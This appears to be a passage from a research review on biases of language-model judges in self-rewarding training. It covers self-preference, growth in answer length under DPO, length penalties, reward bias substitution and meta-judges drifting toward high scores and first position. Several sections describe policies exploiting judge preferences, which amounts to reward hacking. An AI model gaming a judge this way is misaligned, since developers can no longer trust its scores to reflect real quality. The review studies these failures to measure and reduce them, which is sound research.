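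In the most detailed test, *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from all four, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge saw its own text. To measure bias, Awuni and colleagues held the family of the answer fixed and compared the support it got from judges of the same family with the support it got from other judges. Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 percentage points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives a different result, because the difference mostly reflects the quality of the answers. That calculation made Qwen, the strongest family, look heavily biased (16.0 points) and Yi, the weakest, look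 unbiased (−0.4 points).

Text from a judge's own model family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for text from other families. In a regression with controls for quality, style and length, the same-family effect was 0.299 on the log-odds scale. Adding the judge's own probability for each answer reduced this effect by 61%, to 0.116. The researchers make no causal claim, because something else, such as shared training data, could lead a judge both to predict text well and to favour it.

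### How much of the measured bias is real?

A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that earlier measurements did not separate self-preference from answer quality, and they use separate "gold" judgements to estimate how good each answer is. Human votes can also be used to estimate quality, but they raise a different problem when one model is much better than its rivals.

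Wataoka and colleagues measure bias as the difference between two rates of agreement. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its answer and in 42.5% when they preferred the other, which gives a bias of 0.520, where 0 means no bias. Much of that difference could come from mistaken human votes. If GPT-4's answer were really better in 90% of pairs, and each human vote picked the better answer 90% of the time, people would vote against GPT-4 in 18% of pairs, and half of those votes would be mistakes. A judge that was always right would then agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes against it, so its measured bias would be 0.49. These figures are illustrative, but the real votes also heavily favoured GPT-4, whose answer people preferred in 88% of the pairs behind the 0.520.

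*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection. A judge that answered a question wrongly may choose its own answer over another model's correct one out of favouritism, or because it cannot tell which is right. To separate these causes, the researchers replace the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer and keep the correct answer the same. The question is just as hard, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to prefer. They count only the difference in results between the two comparisons as self-preference. For tasks without a single correct answer, an answer counts as wrong if outside judges rated it below the one it competes with.

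They applied this control to four earlier studies, including one by Panickssery and colleagues. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The table shows some individual results.

| Judge | Task | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
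| Qwen 2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 (mathematics) | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-4 | XSUM (news summaries) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Clear self-preference remained on multiple-choice questions, where it was significant for seven of eleven judges. It also remained for several judges on instruction following, translation and truthfulness, but in mathematics it was significant for only two of the eleven. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the remaining self-preference was negative for both GPT models, so they were more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for an inferior summary of their own.

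The 10.4% is therefore a poor guide to any particular judge. Negative remainders can cancel positive ones in the averages for individual tasks, and larger models tended to have larger remainders. Some samples are also small. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, got only 20 of the mathematics problems wrong. The control answers can also come from the judge's own family, and the subtraction then removes some of the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found. Even so, the study makes it hard to read the older, uncontrolled figures as evidence of favouritism.

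### Equal answers, separate criteria and labels

Another way to control for quality is to compare equally good answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models to 100 questions. They treated two answers as equal if their scores, averaged over the two judges, differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three were close to neutral.

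The baseline is the rate at which a judge twice chooses a designated answer when neither answer is its own. It cannot remove the effect of general preferences, such as one for a particular style, though Yang and colleagues intend it to. Every such pair is counted once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline should equal half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict, whatever its preferences. A judge that prefers answers with headings and also writes headings would still count as favouring itself. The negative results may likewise reflect a preference for something the judge's own answers lack.

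Judges can favour their own answers even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve judges whether answers met separate criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, they recorded how often each judge wrongly passed it. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this ratio was significantly above 1 for eight judges, and for GPT-5 it was 20. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it was above 1 for eleven judges, but significantly so for only two.

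GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on that benchmark, so the ratio of 20 doesn't necessarily mean that it made many errors. The code tests that GPT-5 fails are also probably harder than those that weaker models fail, and the ratio doesn't control for that difference. The researchers report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty.

Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers than when they scored answers separately. Yuan and colleagues' judge uses the less vulnerable method, scoring one answer at a time.

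Two of the studies partly reduced the bias. Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote among five judges from different families, which lowered self-preference without removing it. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority. This cut the bias of four strongly self-preferring models by 31.5% on average, though LongCat accounted for more than half of the reduction. Asking judges to write out their reasoning before the verdict is less reliable. When Roytburg and colleagues tried it, self-preference fell in some cases and rose in others, notably for Qwen models. A self-rewarding loop could use the separate questions, but a panel of outside judges would bring in the external supervision that the method is meant to avoid.

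What a judge is told about who wrote a text affects its scores, independently of the text itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models each repeatedly choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored all the selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection in 50.7% of cases, against 10% by chance. Without authorship labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

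The researchers then matched selections for quality and labelled them as the judge's own or as another language model's, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled "own" averaged about 4.9 points and those labelled "other" about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. Panickssery and colleagues had similarly found that swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of their two datasets. The unlabelled result fits the predictability explanation fairly well, because every selection drew on the same sentences, so no author's wording could be more familiar. But it comes from an unusual task, and Chae and colleagues did not test ordinary answers.

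### Repeated feedback without training

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did repeat the judging, although the model's weights stayed fixed. They examined *self-refinement*, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. The revision replaces the old answer only if the model gives it a higher score. They ran up to ten rounds with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE on translation, writing with required words, and mathematics, though not every model did every task.

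Their first statistic, *bias*, is the average difference between the model's score for its answer and the true score:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i\big)$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the score the model is expected to give answer $i$, $\theta_i$ is the true score and $n$ is the number of answers. A bias of zero can hide many small overestimates that a few large underestimates balance out. So the second statistic, *distance skewness*, measures how lopsided the errors are. Let $x_i = \hat\theta_i - \theta_i$ be the error on answer $i$, and take every pair of errors, including each error paired with itself. If $D$ is the average size of the difference between the two errors in a pair and $S$ is the average size of their sum, the skewness around zero is

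$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{D}{S}$$

Errors of −2 and +2 give a skewness of 0 because they are symmetrical around zero. Two errors of +3 give a skewness of 1 because both lie at the same point on one side of zero.

For translation, the scores run from −25 to 0, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. The researchers mostly used an automatic measure as the true score, but a graduate student also rated a sample of 50 translations from Yoruba into English before the first revision and after the tenth. The models scored the translations higher after the tenth revision, although the translations had not measurably improved. Measured against the student's ratings, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. Skewness also rose for all three.

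In one example, the source sentence describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as saying that four rats had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this −11. After two revisions, the translation still said that four rats had developed diabetes, in slightly more formal English. The human rater again gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score. When another system that could see the correct translation pointed out the errors, GPT-4 fixed most of them. Larger model size also helped, as Llama 2's bias levelled off after the fifth round in the 70-billion-parameter version but kept growing in the two smaller ones.

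Xu and colleagues call this growth an amplification of self-bias, but their statistics measure overrating, so a judge that overrates everyone's translations would also have a positive bias. The best evidence that models prefer their own style comes from a smaller experiment, in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased another system's translations. Quality fell, yet the models treated the paraphrases as improvements. Some of the growth also comes from the rule of keeping only revisions that the judge scores higher. Even if its errors are random, this rule favours revisions the judge overrates.

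The same problem affects the experiment closest to self-rewarding training. In it, three open models each translated the Yoruba sentences several times and scored the results, and the researchers measured the bias on the highest-scoring translation.

| Translations to choose from | DeepSeek-MoE | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
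| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

If all the translations were equally good and the scores were correct apart from random, normally distributed errors, the top-scoring translation would be overrated by about one standard deviation with four candidates and two with 32. So the rise down the columns is not evidence of self-preference. Selection can't explain the first row, though, where there was only one translation to score and all three models still overrated their work. Whatever its cause, the overrating matters for a loop that keeps the top-scoring answer, because drawing more candidates gives the judge more chances to pick an overrated one.

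### When one model wrote every candidate

In self-rewarding training, all the candidate answers to a prompt usually come from the current policy. A preference for the model's own text then raises every candidate's score alike, so it doesn't change their ranking. Labelling the answers by author would make no difference either, because they would all have the same label. Self-preference in this narrow sense matters mainly if developers add answers by people or other models to the candidates.

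A preference for predictable text is different, because some of a model's answers are more typical of it than others. Suppose the judge adds $\lambda$ times an answer's log-probability under the current policy to an otherwise fair score. For two equally good answers, an ideal round of training with the previous model as reference multiplies the log-odds by $1+\lambda/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an answer that the model gives 60% of the time rises to 65%, 71% and 80% over three rounds. The shift compounds, with $g = \lambda/\beta = 0.5$ in the equation for repeated rounds. A frozen judge would keep preferring what was typical of the original model, and the share would reach 73% after three rounds.

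The audits can't be used to estimate $\lambda$ because they mostly compare texts by different models. Awuni and colleagues, for example, measured a twofold gap in perplexity between model families. Samples from one model probably differ less in perplexity, so the judge's preference for typical answers may be too weak to matter compared with its preference for length or its ability to tell good answers from bad. Xu and colleagues drew their candidates from a single model, but they measured how much it overrated the winner, not whether the winner was typical. To estimate the effect, developers would need to record each candidate's probability and check whether it predicts the judge's score among answers of equal quality.

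Roytburg and colleagues' control also subtracts errors that a training loop would still learn from. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answer with 62% probability and for another model's wrong answer with about 43%. Under this control, only the 19-point difference counts as self-preference. But if a wrong answer wins for any reason, training makes it more probable.

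## Training runs that measure answer length

Answer length is easy to measure after each round, so it gives a direct view of how a model changes when it trains on its own judgements. Yuan and colleagues measured it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Over two rounds of self-judged training, the model's average answer length and its win rate both more than doubled.

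| Model | Self-judged rounds so far | Average length (characters) | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 0 | 1,092 | 9.94% |
| $M_2$ | 1 | 1,552 | 15.38% |
| $M_3$ | 2 | 2,552 | 20.44% |

The conference version of the paper adds another round, which brought the win rate to 22.97%. The gain per round shrank from 5.44 points to 5.06 and then 2.53, and Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to stop eventually.

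Answer length grew by 42% in the first self-judged round and by 64% in the second. A stronger bias toward long answers in the judge could explain the faster growth, but the second round also trained on 75% more pairs. Two rounds are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Yuan and colleagues accept that length may have contributed to the win rates and say that its relation to estimated quality in their results needs closer study. They also note that a language model supplied both the training reward and much of the final evaluation.

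To check GPT-4's verdicts, the researchers ran a small blind test on 50 prompts. Three of them compared the answers of $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ with those of a baseline trained only on human-written answers. The later models won by larger margins, so the gains were not just a quirk of GPT-4. But the answers in each pair could differ in length, and people may also favour the longer one, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from length.

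Tests with fixed correct answers showed no comparable improvement. Between $M_1$ and $M_3$, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics (GSM8K) and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions (Natural Questions). It stayed at about 69% on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because their training prompts had little to do with these tasks. That is plausible, but the evidence that answers improved still comes from judges whom length could influence.

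### Correcting win rates for length

GPT-4 appears to reward length when it evaluates other models. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 compared 13-billion-parameter models with an older OpenAI model. The win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in the answers. Better models may also write more, so the correlation could overstate the bias.

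AlpacaEval therefore also reports a *length-controlled win rate*, which statistically corrects for answer length. In the leaderboard figures that Chen and colleagues reproduce, this correction raises the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 15.76% to 30.18% and Claude 2 from 17.19% to 28.15%. Yuan and colleagues had ranked $M_3$ above both systems on raw win rates, and that ranking might not hold after the correction.

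Chen and colleagues report both win rates for their baseline, a loop much like Yuan and colleagues' in which the model judges its own answers with a rubric prompt. With the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, the first round raised the raw win rate by 7.1 points but the length-controlled rate by only 2.7. The second round left the raw rate almost unchanged, at 17.9%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 15.4% to 14.1%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both rates rose slightly in the second round. These are small differences from single runs, but the Zephyr result shows that the length-controlled rate can fall while the raw rate holds steady.

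### Two sources of growth

The more obvious source of length bias is the judge, which favors long answers and so skews the training pairs toward them in every round. Chen and colleagues expect this repetition to make length bias worse in self-rewarding training than in a single round.

DPO may contribute something of its own, because it scores a whole answer by adding up its tokens:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

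If training makes every token of an answer 2% more probable, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward is about 0.2 for a 100-token answer and about 0.8 for a 400-token answer. The longer answer gets four times the reward for the same change per token.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this makes DPO overestimate the rewards of long winners and underestimate those of short ones, and so learn more from pairs with a long winner. The direction of the bias doesn't follow from the formula alone. If training lowers the probability of the average token in both answers, as DPO sometimes does, the longer answer's reward falls more. DPO also gives less weight to pairs with a large reward gap, which partly offsets the effect of the larger number of tokens.

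Their experiment is more convincing than the argument. From UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs, they took 27,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model separately on each set. Training on the pairs with longer winners raised its average score on five benchmarks from 49.7 to 51.0. Training on the pairs with shorter winners lowered the average to 40.6, and the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 37.2 to 6.0.

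Lu and colleagues then repeated the training with a modified loss called SamPO, which sums over an equal number of randomly chosen tokens from each answer in a pair. On the pairs with short winners, the average recovered to 49.7 and the IFEval score to 33.9. The data were the same, so summing over all tokens must have caused much of the damage. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also links DPO's implicit reward to length. Its modified loss separates the preference for length from other preferences and produces answers 10–40% shorter than ordinary DPO does.

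Park and colleagues found that a slight preference for length in the data can become a large one in the policy. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human comparisons of dialogues and of summaries. On average, the preferred texts were only 5% longer than the rejected ones for dialogues and 8% longer for summaries. After one run of DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller $\beta$ gave longer answers, as the formula for an ideal round predicts.

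Answers can also keep getting longer when no judge is involved after the start. Lu and colleagues ran a version of DPO that updates the reference model during training but keeps the same labelled pairs. The Tulu model wrote 262 tokens per answer before training, 372 after ordinary DPO and 400 with the updated reference. Compared with ordinary DPO, updating the reference raised the raw win rate from 10.7% to 12.2% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 15.0% to 14.2%.

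The same procedure, with the same training data, did not lengthen the answers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They averaged 421 tokens before training, 422 after DPO and 403 with the updated reference. Lu and colleagues think Llama 3's answer length was probably more stable because the model had already received extensive preference training.

### Growth with a frozen outside judge

Answers can also grow longer when a separate reward model judges them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for three rounds. The first round used existing answers ranked by GPT-4. In the later rounds, the latest model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a frozen 34-billion-parameter reward model, Starling-RM-34B, chose between them. Each round started from the previous model and used it as the reference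 model.

In Liu and colleagues' version without a length penalty, the average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,376 to about 5,600, against 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo. They do not state the unit, but Yuan and colleagues count characters on the same benchmark. If Liu and colleagues' figures are also in characters, Yuan and colleagues' $M_1$ wrote answers about half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, and their $M_3$ wrote answers about a quarter longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. Some of the early growth in Yuan and colleagues' run may therefore have made answers more complete. That explanation is much weaker for answers of 5,600 characters, which Liu and colleagues describe as containing meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning.

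After the third round, the raw win rate was 57.6% and the length-controlled rate was 45.5%. (One sentence in the paper gives the length-controlled rate as 12%, but the results table gives 45.5%. The 12% is probably the gap between the two rates, which is 12.1 points.) The starting model's length-controlled rate was 17.7%, so the model improved considerably by this measure. But its score on MT-Bench, where a GPT-4 model grades answers out of ten, fell from 6.59 to 6.41.

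The answers were about 2,000 characters long after the first round and about 2.7 times as long after the next two. In Yuan and colleagues' two self-judged rounds, answers became 2.3 times as long. The growth is similar, though the models, prompts and amounts of training differ too much for a precise comparison. Because the judge in Liu and colleagues' run never changed, longer answers alone do not show that self-judging has strengthened the judge's preference for length.

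### Penalties on length

Developers can act on length in the loss function or in the labels. Park and colleagues change the loss. They start from the usual aim of high reward with a penalty for drift, and subtract a cost $\alpha$ for every token. The best policy then becomes

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Solving for the reward and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives a DPO loss with one extra term:

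$$\ell = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big] + \alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The extra term penalizes length even though it has a plus sign. With this term, length already accounts for part of a long answer's win, so the policy learns less from that pair.

For example, let $\alpha = 0.02$, and take a pair at the start of training, when the expression in square brackets is zero. Ordinary DPO gives every such pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. If the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the extra term is 2 and the weight falls to 0.12. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the term is −2 and the weight rises to 0.88, about seven times the weight of the pair with the longer winner.

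Park and colleagues used a length penalty to keep answers short while still letting the policy move far from the reference model. With the penalty and a small $\beta$, answers were about as long as those from ordinary DPO with a much larger $\beta$, but GPT-4 preferred them more often, by close to 20 percentage points on dialogue and 15 on summaries. Length and quality can therefore be separated at least partly, even with a judge that tends to favour length.

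Liu and colleagues added the same kind of penalty from the second round onwards, with $\alpha = 0.02$. Average length stayed close to GPT-4's, at 2,058, 1,938 and 2,045 over the three rounds. The length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% and then 50.5%, and the raw win rate was almost equal to it in each round. The MT-Bench score reached 7.02, compared with 6.41 without the penalty. So most of the improvement came without longer answers, at least in GPT-4's judgement.

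Chen and colleagues correct the labels instead. Their method, DICE, subtracts a fixed penalty $\alpha$ from the implicit reward for every character in an answer. They search for the $\alpha$ that brings the average difference in length between winners and losers closest to zero. In the first round with Zephyr, that value was 0.023, which changed the average difference from 1,031 characters to −21. At this value, an answer 100 characters longer than another needed an implicit reward 2.3 higher to be ranked level with it. DICE leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Meta-Rewarding, a later form of self-rewarding training, also controls length when it selects its pairs.

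The table shows Zephyr's results when half of the training pairs came from the original preference data and half from the model's own answers.

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Average answer length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,600 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.023 | 1,848 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| 0.046 | 1,185 | 10.8% | 14.9% |

The moderate penalty slightly lowered the raw rate and gave the best length-controlled rate. Doubling the penalty made both rates worse, probably because the judge began to reject useful detail. Without a penalty, mixing in the original preference pairs barely changed answer length (2,600 with them, 2,570 without).

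The policy's answers may still grow longer when the winning and losing answers in the training pairs have the same average length. Over two rounds of DICE with the Llama 3 model, the raw win rate rose by 15.5 points and the length-controlled rate by 9.4. Growing length could explain at least some of that difference, although the length penalty had balanced the pairs on average. Winners can still be longer than losers on some prompts and shorter on others, and DPO can learn from both.

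### Pressure on other traits

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that penalising one trait can push training towards another. A reward model may give higher scores to long, confident and agreeable answers. If developers penalise length, the policy can still earn a higher reward by giving more confident or agreeable answers. The length measurement then improves while another bias grows unnoticed.

The main evidence is an experiment with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and a frozen reward model. The researchers trained the Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds. Each run had only one round of training.

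As the penalty rose, several measurements changed:

- The average answer shortened from 204 tokens to 170.
- The average confidence that the model stated rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- The chance that the model was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65.
- Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the deterioration.

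It is less clear that the pressure moved to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only four points, while factual accuracy fell by fifteen. Shorter answers might leave out reasoning or alternatives that help the model find the right fact, and accuracy would then fall even if the reward model did not favor confident answers. The paper's explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, so answers sound more confident, and reward models score confident answers higher. Both effects could occur together. Either way, measuring length alone would have missed the drop in accuracy.

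A similar warning sign appears in the penalised run by Liu and colleagues, where accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% after the first round to 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. The length penalty and training on the model's own answers both began in the second round. Liu and colleagues give no GSM8K results for the later rounds without a penalty, so either change could have caused the drop.

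*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot reliably detect this problem, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof applies the same corrected reward to four starting policies. The reward's results on the fixed test are identical in all four cases, but the results of training differ. Training succeeds with the first policy, succeeds but increases another bias with the second, makes answers worse and increases another bias with the third, and only makes answers worse with the fourth. Developers therefore have to measure several traits of the answers that the policy produces after training. The paper surveys 30 published methods, and none was reported with enough of these measurements to rule out a shift to another bias.

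A penalty on length could favour sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that took the writer's side were on average 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the length penalty in the GRPO experiment did not measurably favour agreement. Nobody in these studies tested what happens to a bias that replaces another over repeated rounds of self-judging, where the next judge might inherit it.

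### A judge that preferred short answers

Answers can also shrink. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) describes an attempt to make a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model write less formulaic Chinese. The model wrote several short essays for each prompt, which asked for about 300 characters. An outside model, GLM-5.3-Flash, then compared the essays in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. Qian kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts, and the shorter essay won in 68% of them.

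The median essay had 237 characters before training, 151 after DPO on 89 pairs, and 75 after a separate DPO run on 240 pairs. The paper calls these runs "iterations", but both started from the same base model and used essays by that model. The second run had more pairs and more training steps (480 instead of 300), so the fall from 151 to 75 shows the effect of more training on similar preferences, not a bias that compounded over rounds.

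The result fits the calculation for either-or labels. If essays came in only two equally good kinds, short and long, and the short one won 68% of the time, an ideal round with $\beta = 0.1$ would shift the log-odds towards short essays by about 7.5, leaving hardly any long ones. DPO's sum over tokens did not prevent the collapse. Answers became shorter, as the judge preferred, whereas in the other runs the preference was for longer answers and length increased.

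Some of that preference may have been reasonable. The judge most often cited repetition as a fault, and repetitive essays tend to be longer. After the first attempt, the measured repetition rate fell from 0.114 to zero, and the judge preferred the new essays in 18 of 24 comparisons, with four ties. The second attempt went too far, since a 75-character essay is only a quarter of the length the prompt requested.

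Qian then trained the policy on 90 pairs in which the two essays differed by at most 30 characters. The median length still fell, to 121 characters according to the results table and 170 according to the text. Qian attributes this to the judge's preference for colloquial writing, which also tends to be brief.

Qian got better results by adding a term to the loss that rewards the policy for giving the winning essay a high probability, averaged over its tokens. With a weight of 0.3, the essays became longer again but lost the more colloquial style. With a weight of 0.1, they kept the style, and their median length was 156 characters in the table but 213 in the text. The judge preferred these essays to the base model's in about 77% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

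## Training runs that re-test the judge after each round

Researchers can check whether a judge is changing by having it score the same answers after every round. They can measure its agreement with people, the spread of its scores and its biases, which can change independently. A judge that adds half a point to every score still ranks the answers in the same order, until the good ones all reach the maximum and tie. A judge can also agree with people more often while its bias toward long answers grows, if it gets better at spotting mistakes.

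### Rising agreement with human rankings

Yuan and colleagues held out from training a set of answers written and ranked by people, tested their judge on them, and found that it improved.

| Measure | Trained on answers only | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order as the human ranking | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Prompts with the whole ranking correct | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
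| Answers scored 5 that people ranked highest | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |

Most of the gain in the first row came before the loop began, from the judging examples that the researchers had checked against human rankings. The two self-judged rounds added 3 points, or about 15 more correct pairs out of roughly 500 (the test set had about 190 prompts with an average of 2.85 answers each). The rank correlation rose more clearly. The loop added no new judging examples, so the judge's improvement was a side effect, as Yuan and colleagues had hoped.

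This is evidence against the view that a self-trained judge must get worse, but the test used human-written answers, whereas in the loop the judge scores the model's own. The test also didn't measure any particular bias, such as a preference for length. The loop picks its winners from the top of the scale, and the judge's top scores were not very informative. Fewer than half of the answers that got a perfect 5 were the ones people ranked highest, compared with about 35% if answers were picked at random.

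Other judges have improved less steadily. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the method to mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning. Its training loop also added no judging examples after the start. In several models, judging accuracy rose, fell, then rose again, so a shorter run could have shown either improvement or decline.

### A model that judges its own judgements

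Yuan and colleagues' loop does not train the judge directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role for this purpose, the *meta-judge*, in which the same model compares its own judgements. The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and first fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. Each round then used 5,000 prompts and had these steps:

1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each one 11 times with the same five-point rubric that Yuan and colleagues used. The average scores determine which answers form a preference pair.
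2. For each prompt, the researchers select the answer whose 11 scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it.
3. The meta-judge compares the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and says which applies the rubric more accurately.
4. The results give each judgement an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. The judgements with the highest and lowest ratings form a second preference pair.
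5. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

The researchers expected the meta-judge to have biases of its own. If it favoured the judgement shown first, they gave wins from that position less weight. For example, if the first judgement won 60% of comparisons, each win from the first position counted as 0.4 and each win from the second as 0.6. The meta-judge also favoured long judgements, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning judgement exceeded a length limit.

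### High scores and first place

The meta-judge compares two judgements of the same answer. If one gives the answer a 5 and the other a 3, the higher score may well be wrong, so a good meta-judge should often choose the lower. The meta-judge chose the judgement that gave the higher score 63.04% of the time in the first round and 97.68% in the second.

A preference for the first position also appeared. The judgement shown first won 43.92% of comparisons in the first round and 68.11% in the second. When both judgements gave the same score, its share rose from 47.79% to 87.75%. (The 97.68% probably leaves out pairs on which the verdict changed with the order. If it covered every verdict, the first judgement could have won at most 52.3% of comparisons between different scores, but the paper reports 56.18%.)

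The training data contained answers and judgements but no comparisons of judgements, so the meta-judge changed as a side effect. Training on winning judgements, which were mostly high-scoring, may have made the model more likely to write high-scoring judgements and then to favour them when comparing. A moderate bias in one round became nearly absolute in the next. It is unclear whether the bias would have kept growing, because there are only two measurements and the second is already close to 100%.

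The judge's scores rose too. After each round of judge training, the researchers had it score the same set of answers, written by the original Llama model. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds, even though the answers had not changed. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric asks for whole points. The researchers note that these fractional scores still helped to distinguish between good answers.

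Even when the judge scored each answer 11 times, some pairs still had the same average score. For one set of about 170 answer pairs, the paper reports the judge's agreement with GPT-4 both with ties counted as half and with ties left out, and the share of ties can be calculated from those two figures. Ties made up about 10% of pairs after the first round, 23% after the second and 22% after the fourth. In a comparison run without a meta-judge, they fell from 18% after the first round to 5% after the fourth. The judge trained with a meta-judge therefore ended up less able to tell answers apart.

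The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds and trained only on answers in the last two rounds. They report that the position bias persisted and held back progress in the third round, and that the drift towards high scores made it harder for the judge to tell answers apart.

Scores can also bunch at the top because the policy has learned to satisfy a fixed rubric. *RARE* (2026) counted the initial criteria on which all eight answers sampled for a prompt had at some point received full marks. The count rose faster later in training. In a comparison of two runs from the same checkpoint, revising the rubric improved later training. In Meta-Rewarding the judge itself had shifted, so a new rubric might not have been enough.

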